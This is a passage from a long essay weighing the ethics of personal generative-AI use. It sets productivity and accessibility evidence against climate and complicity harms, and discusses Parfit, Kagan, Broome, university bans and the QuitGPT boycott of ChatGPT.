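This result shouldn't be applied to today's tools. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken alone, these results are compatible with no effect.

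METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This can make the measured saving much too low. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks of two hours, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two tasks of 20 hours, on which it saves 90%. If she submits only the eight short ones, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining, and it had trouble timing programmers who did something else while an agent worked.

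In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a threefold increase for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive but unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase. The researchers could check the published output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

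More output can also mean more mistakes for someone else to find. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 programmers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Individuals did produce more, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per programmer and the failures per code change all grew several times faster than their output. A trial that measures only how long the original programmer takes to finish will miss much of that.

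For ordinary office work, the savings are smaller than the early trials suggested. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 companies for six months, with an AI assistant given to some of them at random. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the study found no change in the amount or kind of work they did. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI, and those who used it reported saving about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour a week.

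In his running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally said that gains like these weren't showing up in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after the American figures were revised upward. A sensible guess is that a regular office user saves one to two hours a week, and that some programmers save much more. Workers lose that benefit if their employer fills the saved time with more email.

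Time saved at home is harder to measure. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that Americans spend 17.8 hours a week on unpaid household work. If AI saved 0.5% of that, or about five minutes a week, that time would be worth $56 a year per adult at $12.02 an hour. A 5% saving would be worth ten times as much per adult, which comes to $149 billion for the whole country. They assumed this range without data on the actual saving, so these figures are not independent support for the $172 billion.

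### Blind users, patients and tenants

Calling generative AI a "convenience" is accurate for a healthy, well-paid person who wants an email written faster, but misleading for someone who couldn't otherwise do the task.

A blind person can photograph a letter or a cooker's controls and ask a chatbot what they show. In 2024 Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues reported a two-week diary study in which 16 blind and partially sighted people used an app to describe their surroundings. They rated their satisfaction with its descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 on average. In a later study with a newer kind of model, the first six participants gave an average of 4.15. The groups were small and the apps differed, but an increase that large probably reflects better descriptions. Participants also trusted the newer app with medicine dosages, where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

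The benefit extends beyond blind people. In the British business department's Copilot trial, neurodivergent staff (such as people with dyslexia or ADHD) were more satisfied with the assistant than their colleagues were. Some people can therefore find a tool very helpful even when its average results are disappointing.

**Translation.** ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University (UNU). If 4.5% of them ask for translation, that is more than 110 million requests a day. Translation between Urdu and English is one of the main personal uses in Pakistan. Many of these users could never have hired a translator.

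Brewster and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT and Google Translate on written instructions for parents taking a child home from hospital. Both did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but in Haitian Creole they did worse and made more errors that could have harmed a child. Of the three languages, Haitian Creole is also the one for which a hospital is least likely to have an interpreter.

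**Medical advice.** Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Some could consult a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, a lower rate than the group without chatbots. The chatbot users often left out important symptoms or didn't know which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe.

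The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones ask better questions, but it is still a strong warning against judging chatbots by their exam results. AI may help more when a trained person uses it. Korom and colleagues (2025), in a study run with OpenAI, examined nearly 40,000 visits to low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients didn't report significantly better recovery.

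**Legal advice.** Chien and Kim (2024) gave AI tools to staff at American legal aid organisations, which help people who can't pay a lawyer. About 90% of the staff said they became more productive. METR's first trial is a good reason to discount that figure, but even a modest time saving would be valuable where most people with a legal problem get no proper help. A tenant who asks a chatbot directly takes a bigger risk, because no lawyer checks the answer.

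These uses are evidence against refusing all generative AI, as Bartz and Watts do, but they do little to justify using it to write a packing list or make a picture of a dog in a spacesuit. Such casual uses are no more valuable because a blind man can use AI to read his letters. The strongest defense of them is that they help pay for a product disabled people need, since the same models serve both groups.

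### What entertainment is worth

Entertainment generally has value, though critics often mention it as if it obviously had none. People spend much of their income and several hours a day on it, and few would call a life of only work and sleep a good one. If someone would pay $2 for either an hour of fun or an hour saved on a tax return, an economist counts each as a $2 benefit.

The value of AI entertainment is how much it adds to the fun people would have without it. A father who asks for a bedtime story about his daughter's toy rabbit gets something that no library book offers. But someone who generates funny pictures for half an hour could have watched a comedy instead, so the benefit is only how much more they enjoy the pictures. Since cheap entertainment is plentiful, that difference will usually be small.

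In a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people who used AI for self-expression valued it significantly more than otherwise similar users, but those who used it to make pictures, audio or video did not. In a 2026 Pew survey, only 24% said they used chatbots to create images or videos, according to Social Media Today.

In 2019, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers reported that the median American would have wanted $1,173 to give up streaming video for a year, $322 for social media and $168 for music. The median for all uses of generative AI in 2026 is $138, and entertainment accounts for a fraction of that. The ranking is only approximate because the methods differ and prices have risen since 2019, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for AI entertainment to be worth as much to the typical person as streaming video.

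People can enjoy what AI makes. Porter and Machery (2024) showed readers poems by famous poets alongside AI imitations, and on average the readers preferred the imitations. Readers who were told a poem came from AI liked it less. Some of the pleasure of art comes from knowing that a person meant it, so AI entertainment may be worth less to people who know AI made it.

Other people's enjoyment matters too. A fake video of a kitten rescuing a drowning child may amuse its maker for a minute and then waste the time of 100,000 people who wanted to see real animals. The maker's answer to a survey leaves out that loss. A story that stays between father and daughter doesn't waste other people's time in this way.

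### When an older tool would do nearly as well

The benefit of a chatbot is its advantage over the next-best tool, counting time and effort as well as the result. Baxter and Watts both argue that nobody needs generative AI, but one could say the same of washing machines, since people can get clothes just as clean by scrubbing them in a bath. The benefit of a washing machine is the hours it saves.

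Suppose the student's cover letter takes 30 minutes by hand, 24 with a template and a spell-checker, and 20 with ChatGPT. At $15 an hour, the ten minutes ChatGPT saves over working by hand are worth $2.50, and the four it saves over the older tools are worth $1. If she would have used the older tools anyway, the benefit of ChatGPT is $1.

This correction can be small or large. In a 2026 study cited by Iscenko and colleagues, Blank and colleagues estimate that AI saves 43–64% of the time people spend on some household browsing, such as shopping. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) had people research cars with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users finished faster and were about as accurate on routine questions, but they often believed the chatbot when it was wrong. The people in Bean's trial, who had questions about symptoms, would have done better without the chatbot. A Spanish-speaking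 parent loses almost nothing by using Google Translate.

Usage records don't show what people would have done without AI. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life* gives the example of a question about a licence at eleven at night. Without AI, the person might have searched the web, waited until morning or never found out. The benefit is tiny in the first case and possibly large in the last, but all three look the same in Google's data.

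The consumer surplus estimates already allow for older tools, at least roughly. Someone who gives up AI for a month keeps their search engine, books and friends, so a reasonable person would ask to be paid only for what AI adds to these. Subtracting the value of a search engine would correct for it twice. However, search engines now include AI answers, and people may not have realised that they would lose those as well.

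For many decisions, the next-best tool is another chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued having AI, as one would expect if the products are close substitutes. The median value was only $2.90 a month higher for paying subscribers than for similar people without a subscription, although this is on top of the fee. So a typical person who objects to one company's conduct loses very little by switching to a rival, and a light user who cancels a $20 subscription may hardly notice the free version's limits.

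## Whether one person's use makes a moral difference

If a student cancels her ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI will probably build the same data centres and train the same models. It's therefore hard to say what harm she has prevented, which casts doubt on premise 3 of the ethical-use argument, that each user shares responsibility. Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly with examples about cars, meat and torture.

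### Sunday drives and harmless torturers

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it would be wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He thinks climate change is a grave danger and that governments have a duty to fight it, but he can't find a moral principle that would make the drive wrong. The climate will warm whether or not he goes, and his exhaust alone wouldn't warm it. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already about to flood.

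Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that people can be to blame for a harm that would have happened without them. If five people push a car off a cliff with a passenger trapped inside, each of them does wrong, even if three would have been enough. He thinks this is because the extra pushers intend to hurt the passenger and are doing something unusual. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does neither, so his argument would excuse them. But the appeal to what is usual is weak, because a harmful habit is still harmful when everyone has it.

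Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case on the other side. In it, each of a thousand torturers used to torment one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one turn makes, yet they all end up in agony. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

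Innes makes a similar point about chatbots. He grants that one text query emits only a fraction of a gram of carbon dioxide. But he multiplies Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours by ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day, gets 600 megawatt-hours a day, and compares a year's total to the household electricity of a small city. He thinks "negligible" fits one prompt but not a couple of billion people each sending a hundred or so a day.

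His multiplication is right, but a year of those prompts would use only about 0.05% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. Also, 2.5 billion prompts a day is only about three for each of the 900 million weekly users he mentions, far below a hundred. Parfit's principle therefore doesn't make text chat a major environmental wrong. It applies more strongly to coding agents and video, where the set of acts uses a lot of power.

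Parfit also rejects using a person's average share of a group's effect to decide what that person should do. He imagines a hundred miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If I join three others, my equal share is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. I should save the ten, because joining the others saves nobody extra. Similarly, the climate damage from AI-focused data centres, divided equally among a billion users, is about $10 each per year, but someone who quits won't necessarily prevent $10 of damage.

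### One user in ten thousand

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes the farm to supply 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, an average of one chicken per purchase.

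The same reasoning works for servers. Suppose an AI company installs another server for every 10,000 new users, and each server uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, causing 16 tonnes of emissions and about $3,000 of climate damage. Only one of every 10,000 sign-ups makes the company install a server. Since none of the new users knows whose sign-up that will be, each should count a one in 10,000 chance of causing $3,000 of damage a year, which comes to 30 cents, the same as an equal share of the damage.

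Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains contain a lot of slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers keep reserves and farmers plan far ahead, so the chance that one purchase affects production can be much lower than in Kagan's calculation. AI companies also keep spare servers and order chips long in advance. If one new user has a one in a million chance of causing a company to add a server, the expected damage falls from 30 cents to 0.3 cents.

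But slack alone doesn't make one person's use that much less likely to trigger an order. A company that keeps spare capacity by ordering a server whenever its existing ones are 80% busy might still need one more for every 10,000 new users. The spare capacity only affects when it places the order. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2019) defends the expected-impact argument about meat against Budolfson. Budolfson would be right about a company that buys every chip it can get, however many customers it has, or about a user who somehow knew that the next order was a long way off.

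John Broome accepts the reasoning from expected harm and applies it to the climate. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he estimates that a typical person in a rich country emits about 800 tonnes in a lifetime, which takes more than six months of healthy life from other people, or roughly five and a half hours per tonne. At that rate, a year of 30 short answers a day takes away about 30 seconds of healthy life, and the heavy agent user's year takes away an hour and a half.

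Broome thinks it is unjust to harm other people even slightly for one's own benefit, but he accepts offsetting as a remedy. On his view, the chat user could continue as long as they offset 1.5 kilograms of emissions a year. Broome's view seems better than Sinnott-Armstrong's. The expected harm from one person's electricity use is real, but so small that a very modest benefit could justify it.

### When another customer takes the chips

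All these calculations assume that a company eventually builds less if people use its product less. At present, shortages of chips and grid connections limit how much computing capacity companies can build. If the student doesn't send her prompt, the company can give the capacity to somebody else, and the data centre draws just as much power.

Economists can estimate how much of a cut in one person's use survives as a cut in the total:

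Share that survives = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

An elasticity of supply of 0.1 means that a 10% higher price brings only 1% more computing onto the market. With that value, and the rough elasticity of demand of 1.2 implied by the IEA's figures, total computing falls by only 8% of the amount the student saves, because other customers use the rest. Over several years companies can build more factories and power lines, so the elasticity of supply might rise to 2, and total computing would then fall by 63% of the amount saved. A year of short answers causes 28 cents of climate damage, so forgoing them would prevent about 2 cents of damage in the short run and 18 cents in the long run. I chose both supply values for illustration, since nobody has measured them well.

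Many people use chatbots for free, so the adjustment doesn't always come through a price. A company with spare capacity might instead raise its limits for free users or give its researchers more chips. The researchers might use those chips to train the next model, which someone worried about extinction would strongly oppose.

A shortage of chips also changes what is wrong with a frivolous request, such as one for a video of a dancing dog. If the chips would have been busy anyway, the request mainly displaces another customer's use rather than adding to electricity consumption. That use might have been a medical translation or another frivolous video.

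These complications make "marginal" estimates harder to interpret. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026), who had spent nearly $6,000 on tokens in six months, tries to measure the effect of one more token. He leaves out training and chip manufacturing, and starts from the roughly 12.7 kilowatts that a fully loaded server draws. His method is sensible if more tokens eventually require more servers. But if the server would have been running at full load for someone else, the marginal figure is close to zero.

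A paid subscription can have an effect even when capacity is fixed, because investors look at sales and user numbers before they fund more capacity. Suppose they react only when a company's reported annual revenue changes by a full billion dollars, which takes about 4.2 million subscriptions at $240 a year. Each subscriber then has about a one in 4.2 million chance of triggering a billion-dollar change, so the expected change in reported revenue from each subscription is still $240.

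Free users count as well. PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele* reports that leaked figures from July 2026 put ChatGPT close to a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. It treats the delay as a sign that the AI boom is slowing, even though most of those users pay nothing.

### Helping and taking part

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that people can help to bring about an outcome even if it would have happened without them. Their act must be able to play a part in causing the outcome. When they act, it must also be possible that the outcome will fail to happen, partly because too few people do the same. A vote in an undecided election meets this condition even if the winner's margin turns out to be 100,000,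 but a vote posted after the count does not.

By Nefsky's test, someone who gives up chatbots to reduce emissions may be helping a little, since the world could fail to cut emissions partly because too few people cut their electricity use. But passing the test gives people a reason to help, not an obligation to help in this way. A person who insulates a draughty house or campaigns for cleaner power stations also passes it and achieves far more.

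Innes once recommended political pressure over guilt, telling academics in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (2025) to demand accountability from developers. Gilbert (2025), writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, also wants companies to be more open about the climate impact of developing their models and worries less about individual use.

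The danger is that people stop feeling guilty about their own use but never press for change. In June 2026, Times Higher Education published an account of environmental researchers who use AI in their work. A few switched to smaller models on local machines, but most shifted the responsibility to others, usually universities and funders. Computer Weekly's *IT Sustainability Think Tank* argues that users have no incentive to change if companies bear the whole environmental cost. This is wrong where companies pass the cost on to users, since higher prices are an incentive, but it's a fair worry about free chatbots.

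Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people who deliberately take part in a shared plan can be guilty of the harm it causes, even if their own actions don't change the result. Thousands of airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz holds that each was still accountable for what they did together, however small his contribution, because each intended to do his part in the attack.

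An engineer who downloads pirated books to train a model fits this description well. A person who later asks the model for a recipe doesn't, because the downloading is over and the user never intended to take part in it. Kutz recognises that pollution by unconnected people is a harder case for his theory, since drivers have no joint plan to warm the planet. Schuurkes's "I accept" has the same problem. Knowing how a company made its product isn't the same as joining in. If it were, nearly everyone with a phone would be complicit in everything that happened in the phone's supply chain.

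Complicity is a more serious charge against someone who pays, because a subscriber enters an agreement with the company and knows the money will help it continue operating. Paying isn't the same as sharing the company's aims, but anyone who despises those aims has a good reason to buy from another company.

### De Fine Licht on university bans

De Fine Licht examines whether a university does wrong by letting its students use generative AI, whatever we think of the students. More than 27% of America's top research universities already have very restrictive policies or discourage its use. He sets out the case for restriction in three steps:

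1. The university has a strong moral reason to adopt a very restrictive policy on students' use of generative AI.
2. A strong moral reason of this kind gives it a strong pro tanto reason, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh.
3. So the university has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict students' use.

He accepts the second step for the sake of argument and attacks the first. Supporters could defend the first step by arguing either that one person's use makes a difference to the harms or that it makes that person complicit in them. The harms he considers are damage to the environment, exploitation of data labellers and loss of students' privacy.

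He finds little evidence that one university makes a difference. Companies will train their models and buy their chips regardless. Water may be an exception, because data centres evaporate more of it as people use them more, but a ban lowers use only if students obey it. He expects many to carry on in secret. Those most likely to do so are short of time or money, and a ban would deny them licensed tools that protect their data better. He proposes instead that universities supply such tools, teach students to use them, and hold supervised tests of the skills students must have without them.

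He also considers a snowball effect, in which one university's permissive policy encourages others. Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might have that influence, but he doubts that a less prestigious university would. But he thinks universities acting together could put real pressure on AI companies, which recruit their graduates and value their good opinion.

California State University encourages AI use across its campuses. Kesar quotes Khosmood, a computer scientist at one of them, who says that half a million new customers give companies more incentive to create new models. That's a much better argument against a contract for a whole university system than against one student's prompt. Even so, half a million people are only about 0.04% of the number who use ChatGPT each week.

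De Fine Licht answers Parfit and Broome too quickly. He replies that one university's effect on the climate is "effectively zero" and that the chance of harm must be high enough to justify intervention. But Parfit argued that tiny effects can matter. Even very unlikely harms also count toward expected harm, so a one in a million chance of losing a million dollars counts as a loss of one dollar. A better reply would estimate the harm and show that it's small. If 40,000 students each asked 30 short questions a day, the climate cost at the rates used earlier would be about $11,000 a year. A university might reasonably pay that for something its students find useful.

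De Fine Licht responds to the complicity argument that exploitation and pollution aren't essential to AI. Companies could pay labellers properly and use cleaner power, and a university can press them to do so while it uses their products. He adds that tools built on freely available models are further removed from any original wrongdoing. The first point doesn't help much, because the fact that a company could treat its workers well doesn't excuse supporting it while it treats them badly. Pressing for reform is a better defence, but only for a university that does it, and he admits that many probably don't do enough.

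### Would the same reasoning forbid computers?

De Fine Licht's last argument is that if taking part in environmental and social harms is enough to rule out generative AI, it also rules out computers, because the minerals in them often come from mines that pollute rivers and exploit workers. A modern university can't function without computers, so he concludes that something must be wrong with the case for restriction.

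This argument succeeds against a rule that forbids taking part in any serious wrong. Few critics need a rule that strict. Watts, for example, excuses people who shop at Wal-Mart when they have no other source of essentials. A university could similarly decide to avoid serious wrongs unless doing so would mean giving up something it needs. It could then keep its computers and still refuse to buy chatbots for writing newsletters.

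De Fine Licht's three steps are compatible with this reply because they support only the conclusion that the university has a pro tanto reason to restrict AI, one that other reasons can outweigh. It isn't absurd to say that a university also has a strong reason not to buy computers made with badly mined cobalt, but that its need for computers outweighs that reason. He gets the absurd result by requiring the university to act on every such reason, a requirement that isn't in his second step.

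The comparison is still a problem for many supporters of a ban. A university that gives up chatbots because they aren't essential should also stop replacing working laptops and flying its sports teams across the country. If it does neither, its objection to AI probably isn't about complicity alone. But a university could become consistent by giving those up too, so the argument doesn't show that the ban is wrong. De Fine Licht has refuted the absolute version of the complicity argument but not the moderate one, so the question of which uses a university really needs remains open.

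### Bowman on use and power

Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, believes that harm always outweighs pleasure and that an avoidable harmful act is wrong no matter how small the harm. But he doesn't think using a model is wrong in itself.

He rejects most of the usual objections. He argues that electricity does no harm if it comes from clean sources, that copyright gives authors too much control for too long, and that one person's use probably puts nobody out of work. He blames poor output on whoever decides to use it. He objects instead to the AI industry's power. He thinks the industry takes scarce water from people who need it, forces poor products on them and replaces skilled workers with machines that only rich companies can own. In his view, using a model is therefore wrong only if it adds to the industry's power.

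Bowman argues that one person's use usually makes no moral difference, because the industry is supported by investors and lenders, "not by the small amount of revenue it brings in". He thinks that if everyone on Earth boycotted the companies, they would be just as powerful and possibly better off, since most subscriptions appear to lose them money. He condemns uncritical use and praise, which lend support to the companies' claims. He mostly refuses to pay for models, though he has spent $10 on experiments. He uses some commercial models free through his university and doesn't object to models that run on his own computer.

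In *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, Blakeley (2026) also blames investors rather than users. She reports that big technology companies have made $1 trillion in capital investments since the AI boom began. Much of that money came from companies like Google and Microsoft, which made large profits from other products long before they sold chatbots. To that extent, Bowman is right that chatbot customers didn't pay for the boom.

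However, his claim about revenue doesn't fit the figures from late 2026. At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $120 billion a year. In March, Rutger Bregman expected OpenAI to lose $14 billion in 2026. If it takes in even $30 billion and loses $14 billion, customers will have paid for about two thirds of its spending. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments also depend on future customers, as its investors know.

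A worldwide boycott would therefore be a disaster for both companies. It would also affect data centre construction, because companies are building partly because they expect chatbot users to buy more, and lenders would become nervous if a billion people left. Masley seems to overlook this when he says, in a line in the newsletter dantaylorwatt, that AI's energy demand wouldn't noticeably change if everyone stopped using chatbots, although he is right about the electricity that text answers use.

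Bowman can't dismiss $240 as a trivial part of the industry's income and keep subscribing, as someone who weighs harms could, because he holds that even the smallest contribution to harm is wrong. Once he accepts that subscriptions strengthen the industry at all, he must condemn every avoidable one. He must also condemn most pleasure drives, a conclusion few other people would accept so readily.

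He came close to admitting this in a later addition to the post. Readers had pointed out that even free use produces statistics that companies can show to investors, and he called the argument "pretty compelling". Still, using a product does not always strengthen its maker. Running a model on one's own computer adds no revenue, and a sceptical review of a chatbot may hurt its maker more than the reviewer's prompts help it. Ordinary paid use, though, does strengthen the maker.

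### What QuitGPT achieved

One person can't do much to a large company, so it makes sense to look at what happens when many people act together. QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, began in early February 2026. It asks people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and switch to another chatbot, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The organisers are democracy activists who worry that AI companies are helping authoritarianism in the United States. Ethical Consumer also cites the environment as a reason to join. QuitGPT says on its website that it wants to push OpenAI "over the edge" and make chief executives think twice about working with Trump.

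The historian Bregman argued for the boycott in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He uses AI every day and doesn't want people to give it up. He thinks successful boycotts are narrow and easy, like those against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, which each had one target and plenty of alternatives. Campaigns to leave Facebook failed because people would have lost their friends and photographs. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, other chatbots are about as good, and OpenAI was losing money and market share. He wants free users to leave as well, because their conversations "still feed the machine". VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) describes him as one of the driving forces behind the campaign, so his assessment is not neutral.

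The campaign's numbers are large but hard to interpret. By 2 March it claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant (2026) explains that this could mean cancelling, signing up on the website or merely sharing a message. By June it claimed four million, based on signatures, social media shares and app data (Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these people had paid for ChatGPT. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI lost $240 million a year, about 0.5% of its present revenue.

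App data provide better evidence of what people did. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that American uninstalls rose 295% on 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number, after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract. How many people left depends on the usual number of uninstalls. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Claude became the top app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

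ChatGPT kept growing, reaching a billion monthly app users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users (*ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that this figure may count some people with several accounts or devices more than once. Four million is about 0.3% of the 1.2 billion reported.

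ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. It reached a billion weekly users later than planned, but the target date, around the end of 2025, was before the boycott began. It has also lost market share to rivals. Bregman says its share fell from 69% to 45% in the year before March, while Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, dates the drop below 50% to June, so they must be using different measures. Many of these customers went to Google's Gemini, which was already growing before the boycott.

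There is some evidence that protest changed OpenAI's conduct, since the company added the wording on surveillance to its Pentagon contract after the criticism. But many people outside the QuitGPT boycott were also complaining, and OpenAI kept the contract. It's reasonable to give the boycott a small part of the credit for the new wording, but so far it has not forced a larger change.

Bregman's comparison with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 also leaves out two facts. Black passengers were about three quarters of the city's bus riders, so their absence was ruinous, unlike a loss of 0.3% of users. And although the boycott greatly strengthened the movement, segregation on the buses ended after 381 days because the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it. QuitGPT also wrongly claims on its website that OpenAI loses three times what it earns. With a $14 billion loss, that would mean revenue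 of less than $5 billion.

Joining the campaign may still have been worthwhile. Suppose OpenAI would drop a policy that does $1 billion of damage if enough people left, and that the number required is equally likely to be anything up to 20 million. Each person who leaves then has a one in 20 million chance of being decisive, which prevents $50 of damage in expectation. If there is only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would respond to departures at all, that figure falls to $5. Switching to a similar chatbot is only a small inconvenience for a typical user, so even $5 may be enough to justify it. Nefsky would add that the campaign could fail because too few people joined, so those who do join are helping even if none of them is decisive.

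This case for switching is strongest when the complaint is about one company's politics. A person who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini sends a message about Brockman's donation or the Pentagon contract, but uses about as much electricity as before. Ethical Consumer's environmental reason for joining is a reason to use AI less, but Bregman works with AI every day and isn't asking anyone to use it less.

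## Weighing the costs against the convenience

A student may be justified in keeping a ChatGPT subscription even if it does a little harm, since almost everything people enjoy harms somebody a little. According to the fourth premise of the ethical-use argument, however, convenience and entertainment can't justify harm as serious as AI's. Whether that premise is true depends partly on how large the harms and benefits are, and partly on which ways of comparing them are legitimate.

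### Adding gains and losses in money

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists put a price on every gain and loss, add them up and recommend the option with the largest surplus. They base the prices on what people would pay for something or accept to go without it. US Department of Transportation guidance, for example, values saved travel time at a percentage of hourly income.

A project can pass this test even if it makes some people worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose gas turbines power a chatbot that its users value at $50 million, and the fumes do $20 million of damage to the neighbours' health. The users could pay the neighbours $20 million and still be $30 million better off, so the turbines pass the test.

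But the test doesn't require anyone to pay the neighbours, and in practice nobody does. Its defenders reply that if losers always had to be paid, one stubborn landowner could block a railway, and that over many projects most people gain more than they lose. That argument is reasonable when roughly the same people gain and lose over time. It doesn't apply to people who live next to a power plant and never use the chatbot, or to those who will suffer most from climate change, many of whom are poor or not yet born.

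The test can also hide losses completely. Data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers of the PJM grid pay for power stations to be available, but the owners of those power stations received the money, so the cost-benefit total changes by about zero, even if some families can't pay their electricity bills.

Income also affects the monetary value economists place on people's time. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, values an hour of a public transport passenger's time at $16.45. Sama's data labellers in Kenya earned about $2 an hour, so an economist who valued their time by their wages would treat about eight hours of it as equal to one hour of a Californian passenger's.

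The result depends heavily on what the analyst includes. When the Environmental Protection Agency repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it claimed that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* calculates a loss of at least $700 billion for cars alone. The agency had left out climate damage, arguing that the effect on global temperature was small compared with the uncertainty, and had counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings. Resources for the Future replies that small changes from many policies add up, so an analyst should include a small harm along with its uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an analyst should include the tiny climate damage from a single AI prompt rather than treat it as zero.

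### The man in the transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment at a television station has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, no matter how many people are watching.

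His reason is that we have to be able to justify a decision to each person separately. Jones can complain about an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain only about missing some football. Adding more viewers doesn't produce anyone with a complaint as strong as Jones's. This reasoning supports critics who refuse to weigh the convenience of having emails shortened against a worker's trauma.

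Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the opposite view, that enough mild headaches could be worse than a death. He argues that it would be worse for a huge number of people to suffer a severe mutilation than for one person to die, and worse still for an even larger number to suffer something slightly less bad than mutilation. Continuing in small steps through broken ankles and sprained ankles, he eventually reaches a number of mild headaches that is worse than one death.

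One could avoid this conclusion by saying that a single case of some misfortune is worse than any number of cases of the next less severe one. Or one could deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Norcross finds both replies harder to believe than the conclusion. Many people find the conclusion just as hard to believe as the replies, and they could reasonably suspect that one of his steps is false without knowing which.

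His argument about speed limits is more persuasive. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives. The main benefit of driving faster is convenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose such a limit. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar point about coal miners, some of whom die horribly so that other people can have electricity.

Norcross considers several differences between fast roads and killing someone to cure headaches. One is that we don't know which people a higher speed limit will kill, but a governor who bombed a city without knowing the names of the people left in it would still have done something terrible. Another is that drivers accept the danger, but children don't choose it, and exhaust fumes kill people who never get into a car. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he adds that most people would accept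 a one in a million risk of dying to avoid a headache that lasts all day. If five million people each took that risk, five would die on average, which is worse than one death. He concludes that five million such headaches are worse than one death.

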